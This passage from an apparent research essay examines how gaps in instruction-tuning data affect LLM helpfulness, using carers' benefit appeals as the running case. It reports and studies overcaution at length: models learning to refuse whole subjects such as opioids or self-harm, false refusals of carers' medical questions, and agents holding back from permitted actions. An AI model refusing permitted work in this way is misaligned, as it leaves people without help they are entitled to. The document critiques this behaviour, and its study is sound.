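Even the copy trained on knowledge questions got worse at them, though it improved at maths. Hu and colleagues think that such questions vary too much to share a method, so practice on some doesn't help with others. This result complicates the argument that developers should add missing categories, because the model got worse at a category after training on 40,000 examples of it.

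Other results are more mixed. When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training on a different base model, it gained 6.5 points on maths and a small but significant 1.4 points elsewhere. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training raised one model's average on puzzles from 9.1 to 24.1. But another model in the same experiments dropped from 67.5 to 29.6 on coding, a skill that maths training had improved in *Breaking Barriers*. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models tuned on maths failed at coding and models tuned on coding failed at maths, in every case. Some of those models had little or no pretraining, though, so they had little other data from which to learn the missing skill.

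The experiments in *NebulaExp-8B* point to one kind of data that does seem to carry over. The ZTE team tuned the same base model on 100,000 maths examples, 100,000 code examples or 150,000 examples of everything else:

| Trained only on | Maths (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 42.5 | 20.4 | 26.3 | 76.5 |
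| Code | 33.3 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 79.1 |
| Everything else | 31.7 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 75.8 |

Leaving out the code examples hardly mattered, since the model trained on everything else was within a point of the one trained on code and far ahead of it on logic puzzles. When the team picked the longest general texts, the maths score rose to 37.5, well above the 29.2 that Alibaba's finished version of the model scored with its reasoning mode off.

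The team warned that some of the "everything else" examples may resemble the logic puzzles. If so, part of this transfer comes from training on similar puzzles under a different label. The same problem could invalidate an ablation of carers' letters. If a developer removes the examples labelled "benefits" but leaves 2,000 appeals filed under "writing", the results will wrongly suggest that the model can learn to write appeals without training on them.

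Training on maths alone seriously damaged the model's language ability. The maths-only versions scored between 11.1 and 17.7 on the language part of LiveBench, a broad test, while Alibaba's finished version scored 45.9. That gap is too big to ignore, though it overstates the effect of the missing general data because the finished version was trained differently throughout.

*Breaking Barriers* and *NebulaExp-8B* both found that training on varied, loosely structured material helped with maths, while training on maths did little for varied material. If that holds more widely, a developer who cuts everyday requests to make room for more maths can't count on the maths to make up for the loss. Both teams used small models, so I wouldn't rely much on this pattern until someone reproduces it on a large one.

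### Reasons to expect the model to cope

InstructGPT gives some support to people who doubt that gaps in training data matter. Nearly all of its training data was in English and very little concerned code, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it could summarise code, answer questions about it and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. The team concluded that InstructGPT had learned something general about following instructions. Because they tried examples rather than making a measured comparison, their finding shows that a rare category needn't mean total failure, but not how good the answers were.

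In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities argued that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that instruction data mainly teaches it how to present an answer. They tuned a large base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and the resulting model, LIMA, did well against assistants with far more training. If they're right, a model pretrained on thousands of appeal letters from the web needs very few more in its instruction data. However, LIMA's examples were deliberately varied, so its success supports using a small dataset more than it supports using a narrow one.

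*MixtureVitae* (2025) tests the effect of leaving the knowledge out of pretraining too. It describes training models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, with or without the instruction, reasoning and maths material. Without it, the GSM8K score fell from 47% to 3%. Leaving out the web pages instead only lowered the score to 41%. Tülu 3 lost far less when its instruction data had no maths, presumably because its base model, Llama, had already learned a lot of maths. Generalisation seems to depend on the subject appearing somewhere in the model's training data.

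Carers' appeals are probably better covered than that, because charities publish sample letters, people post their refusals on forums, and benefits rules are public. It seems less likely that the web has many examples of someone pasting in a refusal and some untidy notes and getting back a finished letter, so instruction data would have to supply those.

Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families and found that as the models grew, gains in the trained area increased more than gains elsewhere. They found no support for the common expectation that larger models generalise better, which would have made all of these results too pessimistic. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, though, and each one had fairly narrow training. Today's leading assistants are much stronger and train on a far wider range of tasks, so they may well generalise better. They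 will certainly write an appeal letter if someone asks, but we don't know how much better the letter would be if their developers had deliberately trained them for it.

### A test for carers' letters

None of these experiments removed care work, complaints or everyday work as a category. Tülu 3's WildChat ablation comes nearest, because the carer's request would be in WildChat if it were anywhere, but it removed 100,000 requests of every kind at once. A direct test would be fairly cheap:

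1. Take a public instruction dataset the size of Tülu 3's. Search all of it for benefits appeals, including the general chat, and remove them. Keep 930,000 of the remaining examples.
2. Add 5,000 examples in one of three versions: carers' appeals, other formal letters, or maths problems. Match their lengths and have the same people check all the answers.
3. Train the same base model five times on each version, changing only the random seed. This gives 15 models.
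4. Have the models answer 700 new appeal requests and 700 requests for summaries of similar difficulty.
5. Ask benefits advisers to pass or fail each answer without knowing which model wrote it. A letter passes if it addresses the reason for the refusal, uses the carer's facts and invents nothing.

The figure of 700 comes from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of d, the number of requests of each kind is about

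n = 7.84 × Σ p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the pass rate and the sum covers both kinds of request, with and without the appeals data. Suppose leaving out appeals cuts the pass rate for appeals from 70% to 60%, while summaries stay at 70%. Then n = 7.84 × 0.87 / 0.01, or about 680. To detect a loss of five points, the developer would need about 2,700 requests of each kind.

Testing on more requests doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the pass rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, then five runs per version leave a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, on the loss for appeals. A real loss of one point would be too small to detect reliably, however many letters the advisers read.

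Fine-tuning Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 processors. At that rate, 15 runs would need 2,880 processor-hours, or roughly $8,600 at $3 an hour. The advisers' time would cost more, so each run could answer a different fifth of the requests. That would leave 4,200 answers to mark, which would take 350 hours at five minutes each.

If the letters are equally good in all three versions, the gap in the instruction data is harmless for this model. If training on other formal letters works as well as training on appeals, the developer needs plenty of formal letters but no separate category for carers. The case for a separate category is strong only if training on appeals produces better letters than both alternatives. Even then, the advisers should mark new letters after preference training. That stage raised Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, a much bigger change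 than removing WildChat made, and it could close the gap for carers or widen it.

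## Testing whether missing data becomes refusal

An assistant can also fail someone by refusing to help. Developers train models on requests to refuse as well as requests to answer, and they sort the requests to refuse into separate categories. In Tülu 3, these examples are part of the safety data, which makes up nearly 12% of the instruction data. If sedatives, for example, appear mostly in requests the model should refuse, it may learn to refuse the whole subject. A carer who asks about her father's sedatives would then get a false refusal, where the model refuses a request that the developer's rules allow.

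### Two lists of requests to decline

CoCoNot, a dataset that researchers at Ai2 and elsewhere released in 2024, covers much more than dangerous requests. According to *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), it has five classes, divided into 26 subclasses, and roughly 10,000 training requests with refusals. The table gives an invented example of each class from the carer's case.

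| Class | Reason not to comply as asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Something is missing or rests on a false assumption | "Is this the right form?", with no form attached |
| Unsupported | The model lacks the ability | "Ring the benefits office for me" |
| Indeterminate | Nobody can know, or there is no single answer | "Will I win my appeal?" |
| Humanizing | The request treats the model as a person | "Did you find it hard to look after your own father?" |
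| Unsafe | The answer could do harm | "Invent a diagnosis that will get the claim through" |

Only the last class is about harm. In the other four, a flat refusal is rarely the best reply, and asking to see the form would be more useful than apologising. The unsupported class also goes out of date. Jain and colleagues give the example that a model that can't browse the web should decline to summarise a web page. Many current assistants can browse, so a developer who reused the 2024 examples unchanged could train its model to refuse requests it can now fulfil.

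Lambert and colleagues put 10,983 CoCoNot examples into Tülu 3, alongside 100,000 from two collections that mix harmful and harmless requests.

Lists of harms cover danger in more detail. A widely used one comes with Llama Guard 3, a model Meta released in 2024 to label unsafe text. Its 14 categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. "Specialised advice" means financial, medical or legal advice, which is close to much of what a carer needs to ask about.

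This harm list has several categories covering subjects that carers deal with every week, unlike the task categories for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. A developer who sorted data with both kinds of list would have a label for a question about morphine only if the question looked potentially harmful.

### How refusal spreads to a whole subject

The mechanism takes four steps:

1. A developer collects harmful requests and pairs each one with a refusal. Suppose 290 of them mention opioids.
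2. Few of the acceptable requests in the rest of the data mention opioids. Suppose there are ten.
3. Training strengthens any pattern that helps the model predict the right response. The word "opioid" predicts a refusal very well, so the model picks it up.
4. Someone asks how to space out her father's painkillers, and the model refuses.

If H is the number of harmful requests on a subject and A the number of acceptable ones, a model that paid attention only to the subject would learn to refuse with probability

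H / (H + A)

which here is 290/300, or 97%. Suppose refusals make up 10% of the whole dataset. For opioids to predict refusal no better than any other subject does, the developer would need 2,610 acceptable requests about them. Real models take in far more than the subject, so this exaggerates the problem, but it shows why a shortage of acceptable examples could matter even when nobody has decided to ban anything.

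The best evidence that this happens comes from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful requests from a safety dataset and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping everything else. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with its refusals stripped out, using the original harmful requests, and tested it on the harmless versions. Training minimised

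α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on acceptable requests)

so α = 1 means the model saw refusals only, and α = 0.2 gives most of the weight to acceptable requests.

| Test requests | Refused before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless versions | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loosest rewording of those | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the loosest rewording of the filing cabinet request, the user asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office. The model still refused nearly half of requests like this, even when training gave most of the weight to acceptable requests.

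Training a model to refuse some requests can also make it refuse others with no obvious connection to them. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline about 2,000 questions about events after its training ended. It then refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) may explain why. It found that eleven kinds of refusal had different internal patterns, but strengthening any one of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same spread during training, with one small model's chance of refusing an entirely normal prompt having risen to about 10% partway through.

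Besides missing examples, the wording of refusals in the data also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed only that wording. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. When each refusal began with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", the model answered only 39% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, and refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they deleted the stock sentence and kept the reasons, it answered 71%, and 80% when the reasons named the specific act that was wrong. On two sets of harmful requests, the share it answered rose from 2% on each to 4% and 5%. The stock sentence is the same whatever the request, so training on it does little to teach the model more than which words come before it.

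### Contrast prompts

A contrast prompt is an acceptable request that closely resembles one the model should refuse. Developers use contrast prompts in tests to count false refusals and in training data to prevent them.

Paul Röttger and colleagues made the best-known test, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts, including a harder set of roughly 1,000. Language models wrote these prompts by softening toxic ones.

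In training, a few contrast prompts can do a lot. Jain and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations, with and without CoCoNot:

| Training data | Refused 379 acceptable requests | Refused unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 1.3% | 55.2% |
| With 10,000 refusals | 31.8% | 99.2% |
| With refusals and 1,000 contrast prompts | 18.2% | 99.2% |

The contrast prompts removed over 40% of the false refusals without making the model less safe. But they also lowered the share of incomplete requests that the model correctly declined, from 92.4% to 86.6%. In the experiment with recent events, one contrast prompt for every refusal was enough to stop refusals spreading to trivia. Lambert and colleagues also found that contrast prompts helped keep Tülu 3 from refusing too much, though they gave no figures.

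The acceptable prompts have to be close to the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 acceptable requests made from the harmful training data. With the general instructions, the model refused 99.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 95.8% of a set of school maths problems. With the 248 matched requests, it refused 59.2% and 1.0%, though it had refused only 16.8% of the OR-Bench prompts before any safety training. The experiment is harsher than real training, since no company would release an assistant that refuses schoolwork, but the comparison between the two kinds of data is convincing. Harm is nearly the only difference within a matched pair, so the model has little else to learn from.

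The matched requests also made the model slightly less safe. On one set of harmful requests, the share it answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Let K be the harm of answering a harmful request, R the harm of refusing an acceptable one, and h the fraction of requests on the subject that are harmful. Going by these two tests, the change does more good than harm if

(1 − h) × 40.6 × R > h × 6.6 × K

If one request in 100 is harmful, a developer should prefer the matched data unless it thinks answering a harmful request is more than about 610 times as bad as refusing a good one. Giving instructions for making a nerve agent might well be that much worse. For questions about sleeping tablets, a developer would have to think hard about how the harms compare and who bears each one. The tests consist of difficult prompts, so the numbers would differ in ordinary use.

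### How common false refusals are

Refusal rates published in 2026 range from near zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and the requests. After one standard kind of safety training, a model in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) refused 23 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (9.2%) and 76% of the unsafe ones. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action at work or hold back. Across 30 setups, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

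*RefusalBench* (2026) gives models identical prompts about biological research at several levels of risk. Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused 0.6% of them, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests. Developers worry about biological weapons, so caution is understandable, but identical prompts can't explain such a wide spread in refusal rates.

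The figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. In *RefusalBench*, 30.2% of responses were outright or indirect refusals, or 47.3% if partial answers and replies that didn't respond to the request are included. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports that a search for stock refusal phrases and a trained classifier gave different refusal rates for the same answers, so a model that merely stops saying "I'm sorry" can look more helpful than it is.

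Combined safety scores can hide false refusals too. *Olmo 3* reports XSTest scores between 78.1 and 93.9 for Ai2's larger reasoning model and its rivals, and each score covers both safe and unsafe prompts. If all 450 prompts count equally, a score of 93 means about 31 mistakes. Anywhere from none to all of those could be false refusals, and if all were, the model would have refused nearly 13% of the safe prompts. Another of Ai2's safety tests has 2,000 harmful requests and 250 acceptable ones, so a model that refused every request would be right 89% of the time.

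### Who is asking

A refusal gap can also depend on who is asking. The most relevant study for people in low-status jobs is an earlier one by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. They tested three models that are now old: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The models gave fewer correct answers and withheld information more often when the biography described someone with little schooling, weak English or a home outside the United States.

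Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether such gaps come from what users state about themselves or from how they write. They had two open models, Qwen and Google's Gemma 3, complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. Some prompts began with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user was described as Black than when the user was described as white. This difference nearly disappeared when the prompt used African American English instead of a biography.

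Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts suggest a simpler explanation. Nearly all of the 1,743 refusals were "soft" ones, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. The soft refusals break down like this:

| Prompt | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 630 |
| States that the user is white or Singaporean (two sets) | 848 |
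| African American English, no biography | 116 |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 16 |

Prompts in African American English got slightly more soft refusals than prompts in standard English. The big drop comes from leaving out the biography, which may have made the prompt look like the start of a chat. The gap between Black users and the other two groups with biographies is harder to explain away, but it was found in one model on an unusual task, and nothing in the experiment connects it to the training data.

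*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of 16 open models, using 15 personas based on race, gender, religion or disability. The models had to compare sentences or rate how polite or offensive a text was. Refusals averaged 14.7% for the Black persona and 12.3% for the white one, but only about 4% for the "man" and "able-bodied" personas. Since the white persona ranked second, the mention of race seems to matter more than belonging to a minority. Refusals also depended heavily on the task and the model. The models refused 1.4% of sentence comparisons and 14.7% of offensiveness ratings. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness ratings, while the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%, though Google's newer Gemma models refused more than its older ones.

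Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. Their prompts assign the persona to the model, which is different from a user describing herself, and none of the 15 personas is defined by an occupation, such as carer or cleaner.

### Who the request is about

A refusal can protect the people a request is about. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 hostile templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve healthcare, and filled in 41 different groups. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B generally refused most often when the target was Mexicans, transgender people, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Americans, the French, men or Taoists. These refusals protect Mexicans more than the French and don't deny Mexicans any help,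 so a high refusal rate here is not evidence that the models serve a group poorly.

The same caution can do harm when the request is meant to help. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what to do in cases involving housing, work, counselling, community resources and caregiving. The people in the cases were American or North Korean and had a current or past mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

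Of those prompts, 30 were about helping the person and 30 were about declining to help. Refusing the prompts about declining to help might protect the person. But a model that refused 58 of the 60 prompts about North Koreans must have refused at least 28 of the 30 about helping them, which plainly put them at a disadvantage. For Americans, the number of refusals to help could be anywhere from 3 to 30.

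Kashif and colleagues were mainly interested in how audits handle such refusals. Many bias audits delete them before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that" contains nothing to score. Deleting them makes sense when measuring the content of answers, but it removes the evidence that one group got fewer answers. When the team put the refusals back, none of seven scoring tools identified the gap. Most of the tools that could distinguish biased from unbiased text rated a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the group with more refusals look better treated. One word list appeared to detect a problem, but only because it contained "can" and so matched every "can't".

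The team's first search for refusals missed 20 replies about North Koreans because those replies used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without them, the ratio between the two groups was 1.15 instead of 1.76. Kashif and colleagues recommend that auditors report refusal rates for each group alongside any score for content. An auditor could do the same for questions about care.

### Sensitive questions from carers and patients

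Many of the hardest questions in care touch a category on the harm list. These are invented, but none of them is far-fetched:

| Harm category | An acceptable question |
|---|---|
| Specialised advice | Can my father take his sleeping tablet two hours after his morphine? |
| Suicide and self-harm | My son has started cutting himself. What do I say to him tonight? |
| Sexual content | My husband has dementia and undresses in front of visitors. What do care homes do? |
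| Non-violent crimes, which include drug crimes | I use heroin and I'm pregnant. Is it dangerous to stop suddenly? |
| Violent crimes, which include domestic abuse | My mother has bruises on both wrists. Could her aide be hurting her? |

The training experiments make it plausible that a model would refuse some of these requests if it had seen their subjects mainly as harms, but none of the experiments tested this. XSTest relies heavily on words with two meanings. OR-Bench includes self-harm and sexual content, but its prompts are toxic requests that a language model toned down. A daughter's account of her mother's bruises is longer than these prompts and gives more context, which could make her purpose clearer to the model or give it more alarming words to react to. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that training a model to reflect before it answers made it less sensitive to single words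 such as "kill", although the analysis covered only five prompts.

Counting refusals would probably miss part of the problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models on harmful prompts and found that Anthropic's models tended to direct people to sources of support instead of refusing, which the scoring software counted as engaging with the request. That is surely the right response to some of those prompts. But if the mother of the boy who cuts himself gets a helpline number and nothing about what to do tonight, the same software would still count the reply as engaging with her request.

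The tone of a refusal also matters. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 requests from all 14 Llama Guard categories to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. When they refused, most of the models usually told the user that the request was morally wrong, rather than citing a rule or a limit on what they can do. The requests were harmful, so a moral objection was often fair. But Li, Wang and colleagues warn that this tone could leave people feeling ashamed in sensitive situations. If a model mistakenly refuses a question from a pregnant woman who uses heroin, she gets a lecture instead of an answer and may not ask again.

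### Political requests

Whether an assistant will help write a leaflet matters most for dissent. Two projects tested requests of that kind, though their published results are getting old. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found in early 2024 that chatbots declined about 40% of 140 requests on controversial subjects. All of them refused to write posts against transgender women competing in women's sports, while most would write posts in favour. SpeechMap, which a pseudonymous developer launched in 2025, tests requests for political criticism and material about civil rights and protest. In April 2025, models complied with 71% of its requests on average, and xAI's Grok 3 complied with 96%. A month later, the developer reported that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 was the company's most restrictive model yet on criticism of the Chinese government.

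Dissent often involves breaking a rule. Li, Wang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around rules whether the rules are just, unjust or absurd. Such a model could easily refuse to help a live-in nanny discuss her pay if her contract forbids it.

The most careful recent audit, Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), examines political alignment rather than missing data. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most conversations, a user revealed political views in small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted a response as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides at length.

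| System | No view given on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% |

Many people would prefer an assistant that withholds its opinions on abortion, and such an assistant may still draft a leaflet for either side, so these figures are poor evidence about help with dissent. They are better evidence that companies handle the same subject very differently and that some systems treat users unequally. Claude gave a view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral withheld their views from conservatives slightly more often than from liberals.

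Refusal rates can also vary by language. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. Many of the people with the strongest reasons to ask about Putin speak Russian.

### Policy, law and filters

Missing training data is only one possible cause of refusals like these. A company may have decided to keep its assistant out of a subject. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models that cover political topics. If those rules require the model to decline, the refusal isn't false by the definition used here, though people can still object to the rules. The law may also require a refusal. Timoneda points to China's rules for generative AI, which require content to uphold "core socialist values". His audit had no questions about China, so it couldn't show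 how those rules affect DeepSeek.

Timoneda argues that political restraint is a choice, because every system was willing to take sides about pineapple on pizza. Those answers show that the systems can give opinions. But a model that had learned to decline anything that looked political would also answer the pizza question and decline to take sides on abortion, without anyone having chosen restraint for abortion in particular.

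Other refusals come from software outside the model. In about 2% of Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, a filter blocked the request. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for clinicians in poorly equipped settings. Its developers didn't trust the model to decline questions about doses, so they wrote a program that checks the clinician's text first. It blocks five kinds of request, including doses for children and doses of sedatives, when it finds both a phrase that asks for something and a phrase that signals danger. On 21 test questions it blocked nine and let twelve through, all correctly. The developers had good reasons, since a wrong dose could kill a baby. But in a general assistant, a filter like this would block a carer's question about her father's sedative, however many acceptable questions about sedatives the model had trained on.

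Researchers can rule out some of these causes by running an open model on their own computers, where the company's filters don't apply. Timoneda ran Gemma this way, and it still declined to give a view in all 900 answers on abortion. The cause must therefore be in the model, although his results can't show whether Google deliberately trained it to do this.

Only experiments that change the training data can tie a refusal to the data. Xue and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Kim and Kim ran such experiments, but their models had at most nine billion parameters and none of their data concerned care or protest. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that training on acceptable requests that look harmful, with worked reasoning, reduced false refusals in models that answer directly. The studies of personas, dialects, nationalities and politics compare finished models, so the patterns they found could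 come from the data, a policy or something else. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's refusals, which could eventually help connect the two kinds of evidence.

A developer could run the missing experiment for care with very little new data. It would write a few hundred acceptable questions about medicines, self-harm, sex and abuse, ideally with carers and nurses, and train one copy of a model with those questions and one without. As in the test for appeal letters, it would also need equally sensitive questions about something else, such as chemistry homework, for comparison.

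If the copy trained without the added questions refuses almost no acceptable questions about care, carers face no refusal gap that needs closing. If it refuses many, and the copy trained with the added questions refuses nearly as many, the developer should look at its filters and rules before collecting more data.

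## Repairing a scheme and giving users a say in it

Suppose a developer finds that its assistant writes poor appeal letters because of its training data rather than a filter or a rule. The developer could commission thousands of new letters, but a cheaper repair may be enough, depending on whether the label, the data or the priority is missing.

### Repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest repair is to split the residual category. Someone reads a few hundred random examples from "other", groups similar ones and names the larger groups. The developer can then count those requests and notice if a filter removes them. This fixes a missing label but can't add requests that aren't in the data, and some leftovers are hard to sort. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used software to group the opening messages of about 8,000 conversations, and 30% fitted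 none of the 22 topics the software found. A language model can propose categories quickly, but Shelby and colleagues warn that schemes made this way are brittle. Each scheme describes one set of logs and has to be redone for the next, so a developer can't easily tell whether the share of requests about care has grown.

If the data has some carers' requests but too few, the developer can set a minimum share, or floor, for them. This has almost no downside when there are unused examples to add. Otherwise, the training software repeats the existing ones. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a multilingual assistant whose developers tried making about 199,500 examples from fluent speakers 25% of the training mixture. Training went through each example more than 30 times, and this mixture generally had the lowest average scores of the three they tried. The developers suspected overfitting, where a model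 memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns from them. The rest of the mixture changed too, so repetition may not be the whole explanation. Still, a developer with 100 appeal letters and a floor of 2,000 would use each letter 20 times.

Sampling from real logs provides requests in people's own words, but rare needs take a lot of searching. If one conversation in 1,000 is about a carer's benefits, finding 2,000 means going through two million. The logs also leave out people who gave up on the assistant, and a carer may not want a developer training on her father's diagnosis.

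A language model could write 2,000 requests much faster, using descriptions of different carers, but there is decent evidence that a model filling its own gaps will repeat them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the profiles of about 500 real people and had it play them in conversations with chatbots. The simulated users leaned towards subjects like work–life balance and universal basic income, and only the real people brought up abortion, UK immigration or Israel and Palestine. The real conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, but the simulated ones on that subject were all rather alike. GPT-4o is an old model and better ways of simulating people exist, but a developer relying on this method could easily miss the requests of both a frightened carer and a striking cleaner.

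In *LAB*, Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024) blamed part of this problem on the examples that developers show the model. Given a random mix of examples, the model tends to write more of what it already writes most. Their method arranges tasks in a tree and shows the model handwritten examples of one task at a time. Adding a task takes only one to three examples. For subjects the model doesn't know, the method also supplies documents, which for carers could be the benefits rules. This should work well for a gap that somebody has noticed. But the method is biased against brief answers, because the model also scores answers from 1 to 3 and gives a 2 to one that is correct but brief and unexplained. A home care aide who wants a two-line text message would be better served by that answer than by one that scored a 3.

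Adding a test gives a need some priority in development. But if a care test becomes the thirteenth in a plain average, a drop of just over 0.4 points on each of the other twelve cancels out a five-point gain in care. The developer can instead set a minimum score for care, so that better maths can't make up for worse letters. In JobBench, Li and colleagues group their yes-or-no checks into chains and give credit only if an answer passes every check in a chain. A similar rule would fail a persuasive letter that contained an invented diagnosis. Developers can still train too narrowly for any test, as Tülu 3 showed with precise instructions, so they should hold back some of the questions.

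The most expensive repair is to commission data from the people concerned. Carers know what they would ask and what a useless answer looks like, and they can write the contrast prompts needed to close a refusal gap. Meta paid $28 to $90 an hour for a dataset described below. At those rates, 2,000 requests that each took half an hour to write and check would cost $28,000 to $90,000. The main risk is hiring whichever carers are easiest to reach, who probably have the most free time.

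### A 2% floor for four missing categories

Take a dataset of 100,000 prompts with the same proportions as Tülu 3. An audit finds almost nothing on unpaid care, dealing with public offices, problems at work, or protest and organising. The developer gives each of these a floor of 2%, or 2,000 prompts, and keeps the total at 100,000, so the existing categories have to give up 8,000. They could all shrink by 8%, or one could take the whole cut:

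| Category | Before | All shrink equally | Only maths shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 35,580 | 32,730 | 27,580 |
| Coding | 15,150 | 13,940 | 15,150 |
| General chat | 12,440 | 11,440 | 12,440 |
| Safety | 11,810 | 10,870 | 11,810 |
| Knowledge recall | 11,180 | 10,290 | 11,180 |
| Multilingual | 10,650 | 9,800 | 10,650 |
| Precise instructions | 3,190 | 2,930 | 3,190 |
| Four new categories | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

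Maths looks like the best place to cut, since Tülu 3 did nearly as well at maths with a third of its maths data, though that third was still far more than this dataset has. Taking the 8,000 from general chat would be a mistake, even though the new requests are a kind of chat, because it would leave only 4,440 of the other everyday requests.

The developer also needs a rule for requests that fit two categories, such as the carer's appeal, which is about both care and a public office. If it counts these requests in both, it will meet the floors with fewer than 8,000 new prompts.

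To find out whether the floor worked, the developer needs a test for each new category. Suppose it hopes to raise the share of answers that pass from p₁ = 70% to p₂ = 75%, a change of d = 0.05. If the old and new models answer different prompts, the formula from the test of carers' letters, without the comparison task, gives for each model

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d² = 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250 prompts

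It is cheaper to give both models the same prompts, because the developer can then ignore differences in how hard the prompts are. Let q be the share of prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. The number needed is then

n = 7.84 × (q − d²) / d²

which is about 460 if q is 15%, or 1,840 for all four categories.

With four tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will show a change by luck. Training runs also vary, so the developer should again train several models on each version of the data.

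This arithmetic doesn't show that 2% is the right floor or that these four categories are the right ones. In most companies, a few employees would decide both.

### Letting more people decide

The volunteers of the Aya project wrote instruction data in languages that are scarce in other datasets. Over eight months, 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up and produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, as Singh, Vargus and colleagues report in *Aya Dataset* (2024). The organisers encouraged them to write about their own culture and history. Telugu speakers added as many sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find, because chatbots had little information about them. Wolof wasn't among the 101 languages the organisers had planned for, but its speakers contributed so much that the project added it.

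*Aya Model* reports, however, that the team had to leave Wolof out of the training, which covered only languages that the base model had already seen. Human reviewers in six languages preferred the finished model to an earlier one about 80% of the time. Volunteers can take only part of the credit, because their dataset made up 10% of the training mixture and translated material made up 70%. The volunteers also weren't representative of the world's population. About 68% were men, more than two thirds were aged 18 to 35, and relatively few people wrote most of the examples.

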